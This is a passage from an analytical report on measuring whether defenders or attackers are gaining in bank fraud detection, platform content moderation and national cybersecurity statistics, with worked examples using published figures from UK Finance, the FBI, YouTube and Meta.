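Their starting point is a simple filter that adds up points for each feature of a message. A word that is commoner in spam than in other mail adds points, and a word that is commoner in other mail subtracts them. The points for a feature are the logarithm of

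(how often the feature occurs in spam) / (how often it occurs in legitimate mail)

If the total is above a threshold, the filter treats the message as spam. The spammer then looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message earns.

The same calculation works for a payment. Suppose a thief's payment is 5 points over the bank's threshold, and the thief has three ways to disguise it:

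| Change | Points removed | Cost to the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Use a device that the account holder has used before | 4 | £30 |
| Split the payment in two | 2 | £5 |
| Wait a day | 1 | £2 |

The cheapest way for a thief to remove 5 points is to use the familiar device and wait a day, which costs £32. Thieves will do this if they expect to make more than £32, and otherwise give up. The bank can therefore use a model that is possible to fool, as long as fooling it costs more than a successful payment is worth.

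A spam filter can also account for how spammers disguise their messages. When Dalvi and colleagues' improved filter receives an innocent-looking message, it calculates which spam messages a spammer would have turned into this one and adds up their probabilities. They tested it on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer could change up to 20 words in each message.

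| What the spammer does | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the improved filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 of 481 | not applicable |
| Adds innocent words | 481 of 481 | 93 of 481 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 of 481 | 164 of 481 |

The improved filter did this without blocking more legitimate mail. However, it relied on exact knowledge of the spammer's costs and method, while the spammer assumed it still faced the ordinary filter. A bank knows much less about a gang, so the last column is close to a best case.

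Dalvi and colleagues then let the spammer and the filter keep responding to each other. Neither settled on a fixed strategy, and the filter's performance alternated between two values. The spammer added innocent words until the filter associated them with spam, dropped them until the filter learned they were innocent again, and then went back to adding them. The paper proves that a simplified version of the game always has a stable solution, in which neither side would gain by changing its strategy. But finding that solution requires the probability of every possible message, which neither side knows.

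The game predicts that fraudsters will keep returning to old methods. A bank that trains its detection model only on last quarter's payments adapts quickly to new methods, but the model may stop detecting old ones.

### How fast a frozen model decays

One way to measure how much offenders and customers have changed is to stop updating a model and test it on later payments. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) found that a model did much worse on payments made after its training period than on payments from the same period. The paper attributes this to concept drift, a change in how likely a payment with given features is to be fraudulent.

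*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested a frozen model over four successive periods and compared it with models retrained on later data. The frozen model's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it caught with the share of its alerts that were correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. A second score, which averages the accuracy of the alerts over all thresholds, fell by 46%.

Retraining helped surprisingly little. The best retrained model scored 0.30 in the first period and 0.22 in the last, so it lost about as much as the frozen one. So most of the decline can't be due to the frozen model going out of date. The later frauds seem to have been harder for any of these models to detect. Part of the drop also comes from fraud becoming rarer, which makes alerts less accurate even if offenders change nothing. But fraud fell only from 3.49% of payments to 3.13% between the second and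 third periods, a fall of about a tenth, which is probably too small to explain most of the 46% drop.

The results don't separate criminals' adaptation from ordinary changes in how people spend. The detectors were also weak to begin with, and a bank's own model, which can use years of customer history, might decay at a different rate.

### Cloned voices, synthetic faces and scripted scams

AI gives offenders new ways to get past both the bank's model and the customer's judgement. Software can copy a voice from a recording, so a caller sounds like the victim's daughter or a clerk's manager. A language model can write a scammer's messages in fluent English and keep up conversations with many victims at once. Criminals also use generated faces to open bank accounts in other people's names. In a "selfie injection", they feed a fake video into the bank's app in place of the phone camera's picture.

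The FBI first published separate figures for AI in its report on 2025. Its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses. Complaints linked to AI accounted for $632 million of the $8.6 billion that victims reported losing in investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

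A complaint counts as AI-related if it mentions AI, so the figure depends on what victims noticed and chose to report. The FBI said it may be too low, since someone who falls for a good voice clone may never learn the voice was fake. But some victims may blame AI for fraud that didn't involve it. Because the FBI hadn't published a figure before, nobody can tell from this one whether AI fraud is growing.

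British losses fell in 2025 for the scams that cloned voices should increase first, those in which a criminal poses as a particular person or an official. This is indirect evidence that cloned voices are not a major new source of losses. In UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which collects data from British banks, losses to criminals posing as a company's chief executive fell by 53%, to £5.6 million. Losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell by 18%, to £55.5 million, after peaking at £137.3 million in 2021. Fraud through telephone banking, where some banks check customers' voices, fell by 53%, to £7.9 million, the lowest figure ever reported. UK Finance credits the voice checks, though fewer people now bank by phone.

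This doesn't rule out a large role for AI elsewhere. Investment scams grew by 40%, and UK Finance attributes the growth to fraudulent adverts and social media posts, which criminals can produce with AI. The consumer group Which? said that advances in AI had made scams more sophisticated than ever. That is plausible, but UK Finance doesn't count AI-enabled fraud separately, so we can't tell from its figures how much of the growth is due to AI.

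### Detecting the fakes

A bank can also run a caller's voice or an applicant's video through a deepfake detector. Developers usually train and test these detectors on laboratory collections, where they know which clips are fake and which program made them. Criminals use newer programs, and their clips reach the bank over phone lines or as compressed video.

Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark that Chandra and colleagues published in 2025, tests deepfake detectors on media that circulated in 2024. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites, in 52 languages. The leading open-source detectors scored 50% lower than on earlier benchmarks for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images. The score measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real media. Commercial detectors and detectors retrained on the new material did better, but not as well as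 human forensic analysts. Both fakes and detectors have changed since 2024, so these numbers are a poor guide to how current products perform. They are better evidence that scores on laboratory fakes are weak predictors of performance on fakes in circulation.

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a bank's call centre takes 1 million calls a month, 100 of them with cloned voices, and its detector catches 90% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of real callers. It will raise about 10,100 alerts, and only 90 of them will be correct. A bank that hung up on everyone flagged would turn away more than 100 real customers for each criminal, so the detector is more useful as one input to the overall risk score.

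An offender who can get hold of the bank's detector can also keep generating new versions of a clip until one passes. If each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, this takes about ten versions on average, and generating them costs very little. The bank can make this harder by keeping its detector private and limiting how many times anyone can try.

### What the usual measures show

Banks and their trade associations report several measures of success, which can move in different directions. Suppose a bank stopped £60 million of attempted fraud last year and £120 million this year, while its fraud losses rose from £40 million to £80 million. Its improved detection model also catches more of the frauds in an archive of old cases.

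| Measure | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of archived frauds that the model catches | 85% | 95% |
| Money prevented | £60 million | £120 million |
| Attempted fraud (prevented plus lost) | £100 million | £200 million |
| Share of attempted fraud stopped | 60% | 60% |
| Losses | £40 million | £80 million |
| Losses in basis points, if customers pay £100 billion in both years | 4 | 8 |
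| Losses in basis points, if payments double to £200 billion | 4 | 4 |

The archive score measures the level, and the amount of fraud prevented makes this look like the bank's best year. The share stopped comes closest to measuring the gap, and it hasn't changed. If the bank had to double its spending on fraud prevention to stay at 60%, each pound now stops a smaller share of fraud. Losses measure the harm, which has doubled. A *basis point* is one hundredth of one per cent, so losses of 4 basis points are 4p in every £100 that customers pay. If payments have doubled too, a typical £100 is as safe as before, although twice as much money goes to criminals.

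Plain accuracy would be more misleading than any of these, because if one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a model that approves every payment is right 99.9% of the time.

The share of attempted fraud that a bank stops is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on how the bank counts blocked attempts. Suppose a thief tries to make the same £500 payment ten times and succeeds on the tenth. If the bank counts every attempt, it records £4,500 prevented and £500 lost, a 90% success rate, even though the customer has lost as much as if the first attempt had worked.

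UK Finance's tables allow the same calculation for British banks. The last column is separate because UK Finance doesn't publish a total for the scams that banks prevented.

| Year | Unauthorised fraud prevented | Unauthorised fraud losses | Share stopped | Scam losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £1,616m | £784m | 67% | £421m |
| 2021 | £1,365m | £730m | 65% | £583m |
| 2022 | £1,168m | £727m | 62% | £485m |
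| 2023 | £1,252m | £709m | 64% | £460m |
| 2024 | £1,510m | £744m | 67% | £484m |
| 2025 | £1,681m | £703m | 70% | £576m |

From 2022 to 2025, attempted unauthorised fraud rose by 26%, but banks stopped a larger share of it, so losses fell by 3%. This is close to a Red Queen effect, with a small gain for the banks. The value of fraud prevented is a poor measure of how well banks are doing. It fell by 28% from 2020 to 2022 because criminals attempted less fraud, and losses fell too.

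Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that banks prevented £810.5 million of unauthorised fraud in the first half of 2026. The figure for the first half of 2025 was £870 million, according to UK Finance. Banks stopped about 70% of attempted fraud in both periods, and losses fell by 2%. The amount prevented fell because the total value of attempted fraud fell.

### From stolen cards to willing payers

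Measuring fraud in basis points can also obscure a shift from one type of fraud to another. Suppose a bank's customers spend £100 billion by card and send £900 billion by transfer. Over the next few years, better card security pushes criminals towards scams, and transfers grow to £1,100 billion.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Card fraud losses | £80 million | £50 million |
| Card fraud in basis points of card spending | 8 | 5 |
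| Scam losses | £20 million | £70 million |
| Total losses | £100 million | £120 million |
| Total losses in basis points of all payments | 1 | 1 |

The card rate has improved a lot and the overall rate hasn't changed, but customers and banks have lost 20% more. Scams account for the whole increase, since card losses fell. A bank that reports only its card rate would leave scams out.

In Britain, card fraud fell from 8.4 basis points of spending in 2016 to 5.7 in 2025. Most of that fall came from people spending more on their cards, since losses fell only 4%, from £618 million to £595 million. Scams made up 35% of all fraud losses in 2020 and 45% in 2025. In the first half of 2026, scam losses rose 22% to £316 million, or 48% of the total.

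The European figures show a similar pattern. Fraud in the European Economic Area stayed at around 0.002% of the value of payments in 2024, while losses rose from €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion, according to the European Banking Authority's (2025) summary of its joint report with the European Central Bank. A rate that rounds to 0.002% could be anywhere between 0.0015% and 0.0025%, so here too a fairly large increase might not show. A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report on payment fraud* reports that losses rose by 24% on bank transfers and by 4% on cards.

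European law requires banks to check a payer's identity in at least two ways for many electronic payments, for example with a password and a code sent to a phone. The joint report found that this works well against the fraud it was meant to stop. But as Payment Expert (2025) explains, a check on who is making a payment can't detect that someone is deceiving the payer. In the United States, the FBI's IC3 recorded $8.6 billion of investment fraud in 2025, compared with $282 million of card and cheque fraud. The real difference is smaller, since people whose cards are misused probably complain to their bank rather than the FBI.

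It is hard to prove that the same criminals moved from cards to scams, because scams could have grown anyway as more people shopped and invested online. In the British data, losses fell in the four types of scam where criminals divert a payment meant for somebody else, such as a builder or the victim's own bank. Losses rose by 35% in the four types where victims pay the person they intended to pay, who turns out to be a fraud. These scams involve fake sellers, fake investments, fake romances, and fees for a prize or loan that never comes.

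The feedback loop is one possible explanation. The victim of a fake investment may believe in it for years, so the bank gets its fraud labels very late. Romance scams involve nearly ten payments on average, often starting small, and each may look normal. But slow feedback doesn't easily explain why purchase scams also grew by 20%, since people notice fairly soon when a parcel doesn't arrive. A simpler explanation fits all four types. British banks now check whether the name on an account matches the name the payer typed in, which exposes a diverted payment but not a dishonest seller using their own account.

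Banks confirm many of these scams long after they begin, so some of the losses recorded for 2025 belong to earlier years. The main figure for scam attempts comes from BioCatch, which sells fraud detection. In its data from nine British institutions, attempts rose by 62% in 2025, while UK Finance's count of successful scams rose by 7%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that an attempt was about a third less likely to succeed, but BioCatch's count also rises when its software gets better at spotting attempts.

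Rules about who pays for fraud can also shift it to other kinds of payment. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most scam victims for transfers between UK accounts at different banks. Which? noted that scams grew sharply in the transfers the rule doesn't cover. The number of fraudulent payments within a single bank rose by 269% in 2025, and the number of international ones by 106%. These increases were from a small base, and together they added £22 million to losses, compared with £77 million from Faster Payments, the UK's main system for instant transfers, where the rule applies.

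Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that an independent review found Britain's scam policies had reduced fraud losses in their first year. This is consistent with the rise in UK Finance's total if losses would have risen further without the policies. UK Finance's figures also cover more kinds of payment than the rule does.

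## Content moderation and the share of harmful content that users see

A social media platform has to look for the harmful content that gets past its defences to find out how much there is, because people who see a spam post or a violent video may scroll past without reporting it. A bank, by contrast, eventually hears about most card fraud because customers complain about the missing money.

### From upload to appeal

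YouTube's moderation process is typical. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, software scans each video and comment as soon as someone tries to publish it. The software automatically removes spam, and it uses digital fingerprints to recognise and remove new copies of videos that reviewers have already banned. Most other suspicious videos go to human reviewers. Users can also report videos, and a person checks each reported video before YouTube acts. YouTube normally gives a warning for a first violation, and it removes the channel after three more within 90 days. If an uploader appeals, a person reviews the decision.

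Google's *Transparency Report* lists 9.5 million videos that YouTube removed in the last quarter of 2024, of which software was the first to flag 9.1 million. More than half had no views before they were removed. But about 120,000, or 1.3%, had more than 10,000 views each. Those videos had at least 1.2 billion views in total, more than the 90% of removed videos with 100 views or fewer could have had between them. A platform can therefore catch most harmful videos early and still show users a lot of harmful content.

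### What AI changes for each side

Fingerprints work well against a spammer who posts the same video 10,000 times, because reviewers have to judge it only once. A generative model can make 10,000 different versions, and software or reviewers have to judge each one separately. Language models also write fluent posts in languages the spammer doesn't speak, without the clumsy phrasing that used to expose many fake accounts.

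Attackers already use AI to produce content and find targets. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of more than 500,000 accounts and pages that used AI-generated posts to attract people and pick out targets for gift-card fraud. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a Pakistani political network that used AI to choose targets, write in several languages and make realistic videos.

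Moderators benefit from the same models. A language model can read a post together with the replies around it and the platform's written rules, so it can tell a slur from a complaint that quotes the slur. It can do this cheaply and in languages for which the platform has few reviewers. In one test, large language models beat both Meta's existing software and its human reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonate celebrities, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta gave no scores. It plans to move much of its routine review to such models over the next few years.

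Software that recognised AI-written text would be of limited help, because most AI-written posts break no rule. Meta told a UK parliamentary committee that when it investigates covert influence networks, it looks at how accounts behave and ignores what they post. Better writing doesn't hide signs such as 300 accounts sharing a few devices or always posting within the same minute. In its evidence, Meta (2026) listed six networks it had disrupted in the first half of 2026, with about 1,450 Facebook and 704 Instagram accounts in total. The list doesn't show how many networks went unnoticed.

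Human-verification tests, which ask new users to pick out traffic lights or copy distorted letters, work only while software is worse than people at the task. Current models read images well, so these tests are a weak barrier on their own. Neither Meta nor YouTube regularly reports how often AI passes these tests or how often reviewers mistake AI-written text for human writing.

### Removals and the proactive rate

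The simplest published measure is the number of items removed. TikTok removed 184 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of all uploads, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). This number rises when moderators improve and also when attackers post more, and it doesn't show how much is left. *Measuring Risk II* (2026), by KGI, a Georgetown University institute, cites court documents indicating that Snapchat's owner deleted 2,430 accounts of under-13s in December 2021. In the same month it had identified 43 million users who might be under 13.

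Platforms also publish a *proactive rate*, which is the share of removed items that the platform found before any user reported them:

proactive rate = items removed before a report ÷ all items removed

Items that the platform missed appear nowhere in the formula. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 items, 950 of them before any report.

| Case | Removed before a report | Removed after a report | Missed | Proactive rate | Share of bad items removed |
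|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few missed | 950 | 50 | 1,000 | 95% | 50% |
| Many missed | 950 | 50 | 100,000 | 95% | 1% |
| Few missed, and users report more | 950 | 150 | 900 | 86% | 55% |

The platform removes more bad content in the bottom row than in the top row but gets a worse score. This could happen to Meta in Europe, because it made it easier in November 2026 for EU users to report illegal content (Hutchinson 2026, *Meta streamlines reporting options for EU users*).

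YouTube misread its own detection rate in 2021, when it wrote in *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* that its software could detect 94% of all violating content on the site. It can only have meant 94% of the videos it removed, since nobody had a list of the violating videos it missed.

Meta's proactive rate for fake accounts on Facebook responds little to events. It stayed above 99% while the number of fake accounts Meta removed fell from 1.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to 687 million in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025. In its report under the EU's disinformation code, Meta (2026) estimated that the fake accounts remaining were about 4% of daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. Rounding could account for much of that increase. If it is real, fake accounts became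 more common in a quarter when Meta removed 59% more of them than in the previous quarter and found nearly all of those before anyone reported them.

Meta removed 159 million scam adverts in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. In December 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect users from scam adverts, some of which used AI-generated public figures. Smalley (2026) reports that these scam adverts had drawn billions of impressions in the EU. Both figures can be right, because the 92% covers only adverts that Meta found.

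### Sampling what people see

*Prevalence* is the share of all content views that go to content breaking the platform's rules. YouTube's version, the *violative view rate*, covers views of videos. To estimate it, YouTube samples views, has reviewers check the videos and calculates the share that break its rules. Because the sample comes from everything people watched, it includes videos that moderation software and users missed. A video's chance of being drawn is proportional to its views, so the estimate reflects how often people saw videos that break the rules.

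The main difficulty is that violations are rare. If 0.1% of views are violating, a random sample of 10,000 views will contain about 10 violations, give or take 6, and the estimate could easily be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.16%. The sample size needed for a 95% margin of error of e is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

where p is the prevalence. For a margin of 0.01 percentage points at a prevalence of 0.1%, reviewers have to label about 380,000 views.

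*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a cheaper method, in which a model rates how risky each view looks and the platform samples risky views more often. Suppose the model rates 10,000 of a million views as risky, and reviewers label 5,000 from the risky group and 5,000 from the rest. They find 400 violations among the risky views and one among the others. Each labelled view in the risky group stands for 2 views and each of the others stands for 198, so the estimate is

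400 × 2 + 1 × 198 = 998 violating views, or about 0.1%

The model's ratings affect only which views get into the sample, not what counts as a violation, so a fake that fools the model can still turn up among the sampled low-risk views. But each violation found there adds 198 views to the estimate, so the method is least precise for the violations that fool the model.

### What the figures show

YouTube's violative view rate fell steeply after 2017 and has been close to 0.1% since late 2021, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

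| Last quarter of | Violating views per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 63–72 |
| 2018 | 23–27 |
| 2019 | 16–18 |
| 2020 | 16–18 |
| 2021 | 12–14 |
| 2022 | 9–11 |
| 2023 | 11–12 |
| 2024 | 8–9 |

Over the same seven years, the number of videos that YouTube removed rose only slightly, from about 8 million a quarter to 9.5 million. Removal counts therefore don't reflect the fall of more than 80% in the share of views that went to harmful videos.

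The measured rate has been flat since 2021, which looks like a Red Queen effect but could also be a measurement floor. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless video in 2,000 as a violation, the measured rate can't fall below 0.05% however good the software gets.

Meta reports prevalence separately for each type of violation. The largest recent changes come from its *Integrity Reports* and from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026):

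| Type of content | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q2 2026 | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, Facebook | 0.19–0.20% | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% | Adjusted detection software, then events in the news |
| Violence, Instagram | no notable change | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% | Events in the news |
| Nudity, Facebook | no notable change | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% | Language models closed gaps in enforcement |
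| Nudity, Instagram | 0.06–0.07% | 0.09–0.11% | no notable change | Better training for the people who label samples |

The last row reflects a change in measurement. Reviewers learned to recognise more violations, so the measured prevalence rose by about half, with no sign that people saw more nudity. The same happened with violent content on Facebook in 2024, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), and with three types of content in the third quarter of 2025.

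Changes to the rules also prevent like-for-like comparisons over time. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, so comments that are now allowed no longer count towards prevalence, however many people see them. It also stopped using software to look for less serious violations and began to wait for users to report them, which should lower the proactive rate for those violations.

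This may explain why Meta has described prevalence since then as consistent across most types of violation, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*). The group counted comments that met its own definition, while Meta measures the share of views that go to content breaking its current rules.

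Stricter rules raise the share of views that count as violations. YouTube's violative view rate rose slightly because the platform tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. A platform could keep its figures comparable over time by labelling one sample under both the old and new rules and publishing both results.

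The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess their risks every year and to take effective measures against them. KGI found that neither Snap's nor YouTube's 2025 assessment contained the data needed to judge whether the measures work. Snap had measured the prevalence of self-harm content in 2023 and 2025, which is the data an outsider would need, but it blacked out the results.

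### Violations that reviewers can't recognise

Prevalence is only as good as the labels. If reviewers recognise a share s of violations and wrongly flag a share f of harmless items, then

measured prevalence = true prevalence × s + (1 − true prevalence) × f

AI-made violations could lower s without anyone noticing. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of ordinary violations but only 20% of AI-made ones, and never flag harmless items.

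| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary violations, share of views | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| AI-made violations, share of views | 0% | 0.10% |
| True prevalence | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| Measured prevalence | 0.09% | 0.065% |

If users saw 50% more violating content while the published figure fell by more than a quarter, YouTube's 95% confidence intervals would not reveal the problem, because they leave out reviewers' mistakes. Google hired a statistician at Analysis Group to review its sampling and calculations, but reviewers can still mislabel content in a sound sample.

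How much this matters depends on the type of violation. Reviewers can judge a gory video without knowing whether a camera or a model made it, but an impersonator's profile or a coordinated campaign breaks the rules because of who is behind it, which a single post may not reveal. AI helps attackers most with this second type of violation, which the published figures cover badly. YouTube's violative view rate leaves out spam, although spam accounted for 87% of the channels and 82% of the comments that YouTube removed in the last quarter of 2024. Meta told the parliamentary committee that it can give a prevalence figure for bullying but not for misinformation.

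Platforms can test their reviewers by planting items with known answers in the samples. If reviewers recognise 120 of 200 planted AI-made fakes, their detection rate, s, is about 60%. If they also flag almost nothing by mistake, a measured prevalence of 0.06% for that type of fake suggests a true prevalence of 0.10%. In general, the corrected figure is (measured prevalence − f) / (s − f), where f is the share of other items that reviewers wrongly count as fakes of that type. The platform has to make or collect the planted fakes itself, so the test overstates s if attackers have moved on to better tools.

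Specialists can also relabel some of the items that ordinary reviewers passed as harmless. This is expensive, because if reviewers miss violations in 0.05% of views, specialists who check 10,000 views will find about five. In a related check, YouTube asks its most experienced moderators to apply draft guidelines before a new rule takes effect, and extends the trial to hundreds of others only if the first group is very accurate, according to YouTube's *Singapore Code of Practice for Online Safety Transparency Report* (2025). The trial shows whether moderators can apply a rule, but doesn't test whether they can recognise a fake.

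Investigations are a better source of test items. When a platform uncovers a network through shared devices or payments, it can check how reviewers had labelled the network's posts. Those posts are real attackers' recent work, so the share that reviewers caught is a fairer estimate of s. This estimate still leaves out networks that no investigation has found.

AI now does some of the labelling too. In March 2026 Meta announced that AI would help it measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The next enforcement report showed the fall in nudity on Facebook, which Meta credits to language models that find and remove more of it. That may well be right, but the way Meta measures prevalence may have changed at about the same time. Measured prevalence could also be misleading if one model screened every post and then labelled the sample. The model would miss the same violations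 both times, so measured prevalence would be close to zero however many got through. Platforms can reduce this risk by labelling with a different model and having people check some of its labels.

### Wrongful removals

A platform could reduce the prevalence of harmful content to almost zero by removing every post that looked slightly suspicious. So a measure of the gap between moderators and attackers has to include the harm that moderation does to people who broke no rules.

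Meta began publishing its *enforcement precision*, the share of removals that were correct, in late 2025. It was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of that year, and about 91% and 92% by mid-2026, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also presents the same mistakes as less than 0.1% of everything people posted, which sounds much better. There were at least 36.5 million mistaken removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*.

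A platform's precision, the share of its removals that are correct, can rise just because spammers post more. Suppose a platform correctly removes 9 million posts and wrongly removes 1 million, for a precision of 90%. If spammers then post three times as much and the software catches the same share of spam, the platform correctly removes 27 million posts. Precision rises to 96%, though the platform still wrongly removes 1 million posts. The share of legitimate posts that a platform removes doesn't depend on the amount of spam.

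Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's AI moderation has deleted whole Facebook and Instagram accounts in error, and that users who appeal often reach another AI system. The accounting firm KPMG compared the audits required by the Digital Services Act and found that content moderation, especially complaint handling, drew more negative opinions than any other area. Appeals also undercount mistakes, since some people never appeal.

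Even when moderators catch AI-made content, it can lead them to wrongly penalise more human creators. In 2026 YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views in a campaign against mass-produced AI videos. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports complaints from people who make their own videos without showing their faces and say the campaign penalises them too. The more closely AI videos resemble theirs, the more of these creators YouTube will penalise for each AI channel it removes.

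Meta's record since January 2025 is hard to judge because the company loosened its rules that month. By the middle of the year it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), and prevalence stayed about the same for most types of content. This would normally mean that moderators had gained on attackers. But looser rules improve both figures by themselves, because a post that the rules now allow doesn't count towards prevalence, and software that no longer looks for it can't remove it by mistake. Meta would have to publish prevalence and wrongful removals from before and after the change, measured under one set of rules, to separate better moderation from looser rules.

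## What national and industry statistics say about who is ahead

No one can sample all the attacks on a country's computers the way moderators and banks can sample their own traffic, so governments rely on figures from security companies, insurers and the police. In 2025, Healey and Jain, researchers at Columbia University, tried to combine these figures to work out whether attackers or defenders are winning.

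### What defenders would see if they were gaining

Healey and Jain define winning as lastingly shifting advantages away from attackers across the whole internet. An earlier presentation, *Is Defense Winning?* by Healey, Jain and Dab (2024), describes a scale that runs from attackers struggling to achieve even simple goals against poorly funded organisations to even advanced defenders struggling to stop basic attacks. Defenders were near the end that favours them until about 1970, while computers stood in locked rooms with trusted staff. Attackers gained the advantage when networks let strangers reach those computers from anywhere.

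One way to judge whether defenders are gaining is to list the changes one would expect to see if they were, then check whether statistics from different sources move that way.

| Area | What one would expect if defenders were gaining | What Healey and Jain found |
|---|---|---|
| Threat: how attackers work | Attackers give up easy methods, such as using stolen passwords, for harder ones; victims notice intruders sooner and without outside help | Harder methods since 2021; about 25% fewer breaches that depend on tricking someone; more victims detecting intruders themselves |
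| Threat: attackers' business | Lower profits, small groups closing, trouble recruiting | Mostly anecdotes |
| Vulnerability | Less severe flaws, fewer old flaws still in use | Share of programs without a common serious flaw up from 32% in 2020 to 52% in 2025; serious findings in security tests down from 20% to 11% |
| Consequence | Fewer incidents, lower losses, fewer catastrophes | Most series getting worse |

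Healey and Jain treat individual indicators as ambiguous and look for agreement among several. For example, they count a rise in the number and price of zero-days as good news, because it suggests that attackers can no longer get in through old flaws. But AI that finds flaws cheaply would also raise the number of zero-days. Price helps distinguish the two explanations, since pressure from defenders should raise it and cheaper searching should lower it. In the figures from before mid-2025, both number and price were rising, which fits Healey and Jain's reading. Prices since then would be a useful test of whether AI has changed these trends.

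According to the presentation, the data don't allow rigour yet and perhaps never will, and the aim is to have indicators that are good enough for public policy. Healey and Jain planned to follow the 2025 framework with a fuller catalogue of indicators and then an annual report, but no annual report seems to have appeared yet.

### Better defence and more harm

The bad news about consequences comes largely from the *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), for which the research firm Cyentia Institute analysed a database of more than 150,000 publicly known incidents. CISA sponsored the study.

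| | 2008 | 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported per quarter | about 450 | about 3,000 | 6.5 times |
| Chance that a typical firm has an incident in a year | 2.5% | 9.3% | 3.7 times |
| Median loss per incident, in 2024 dollars | $190,000 | $2.9 million | 15.2 times |
| Median loss as a share of the victim's annual revenue | 0.08% | 0.65% | nearly 8 times |

Defences can improve while these figures get worse, because the number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

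recorded incidents = attacks × share that succeed × share that become public

The improvements Healey and Jain report are mostly in the share of attacks that succeed. If that share has halved since 2008 and the share of incidents that become public hasn't changed, 6.5 times as many recorded incidents means 13 times as many attacks. If incidents are also twice as likely to become public now, there are 6.5 times as many attacks.

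Cyentia attributes some of the early rise to new laws that made companies disclose breaches. Those laws also revealed small leaks, and the median loss from accidental disclosures and misuse by insiders fell from about $150,000 to $7,000. But more reports of small incidents would lower the overall median, so better reporting can't explain why losses rose.

A different weakness of the 15-fold rise in losses is that most records contain no loss figure. The rise is also calculated from the end of a trend line, $2.9 million. The study's median for losses recorded in 2024 is $950,000, only five times the 2008 figure. The source of the records matters even more. Among 2024 incidents that the company Feedly collected mainly from news coverage, the median loss was $28.5 million, 30 times the $950,000 median, because journalists write about big losses. Losses have probably risen, but the size of the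 increase is very uncertain.

Companies' growing dependence on computers could explain some of the growth in ransomware losses, because a company that runs everything on computers loses more each day that ransomware shuts it down. The median ransomware loss grew 20-fold, to $3.2 million. But dependence alone should also have increased losses from other break-ins, and the largest of those shrank. Their 90th percentile, the level that only one loss in ten exceeds, fell from $221 million to $7.4 million.

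Healey and Jain's argument that pressure leaves fewer but more dangerous criminals could also explain larger losses. FBI figures partly fit this argument, showing fewer complaints but much higher losses. But their framework also predicts that small criminal groups will close or merge into larger ones, and this doesn't seem to be happening. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) summarises more than 800 incidents that the security firm S-RM handled in 2025, and describes ransomware groups as expanding and fragmenting. This counts against the idea that there are fewer attackers, but it doesn't prove that the pressure has eased, because police action can break a large gang into several small ones.

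Victims' losses and criminals' income can also move in opposite directions. Ransomware revenue fell 35% in 2024, according to the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis, because more victims refused to pay, but the number of victims stayed at or near a record. A company that refuses still has to rebuild its systems, so defenders can make crime less profitable without making victims much better off.

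### Dividing by the size of the internet

Banks measure fraud losses as a share of the money their customers move, and platforms measure views of harmful content as a share of all views. There is no agreed denominator for computer attacks. In *Counting the Costs*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Scott (2025) argues that raw totals mislead because more people, devices and money come online each year, which increases the number of potential criminals and victims. Scott compares this with violent crime, which officials measure per person.

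Jardine (2015), in *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think*, had already recalculated security statistics for 2008 to 2014 in this way. Some of the trends reverse, as the table shows. The figures for browser flaws per internet user are calculated from Jardine's totals.

| Measure | 2008 | 2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new software flaws | 5,562 | 6,549 | +18% |
| All new flaws per million internet users | 3.56 | 2.24 | −37% |
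| New web browser flaws | 232 | 639 | +175% |
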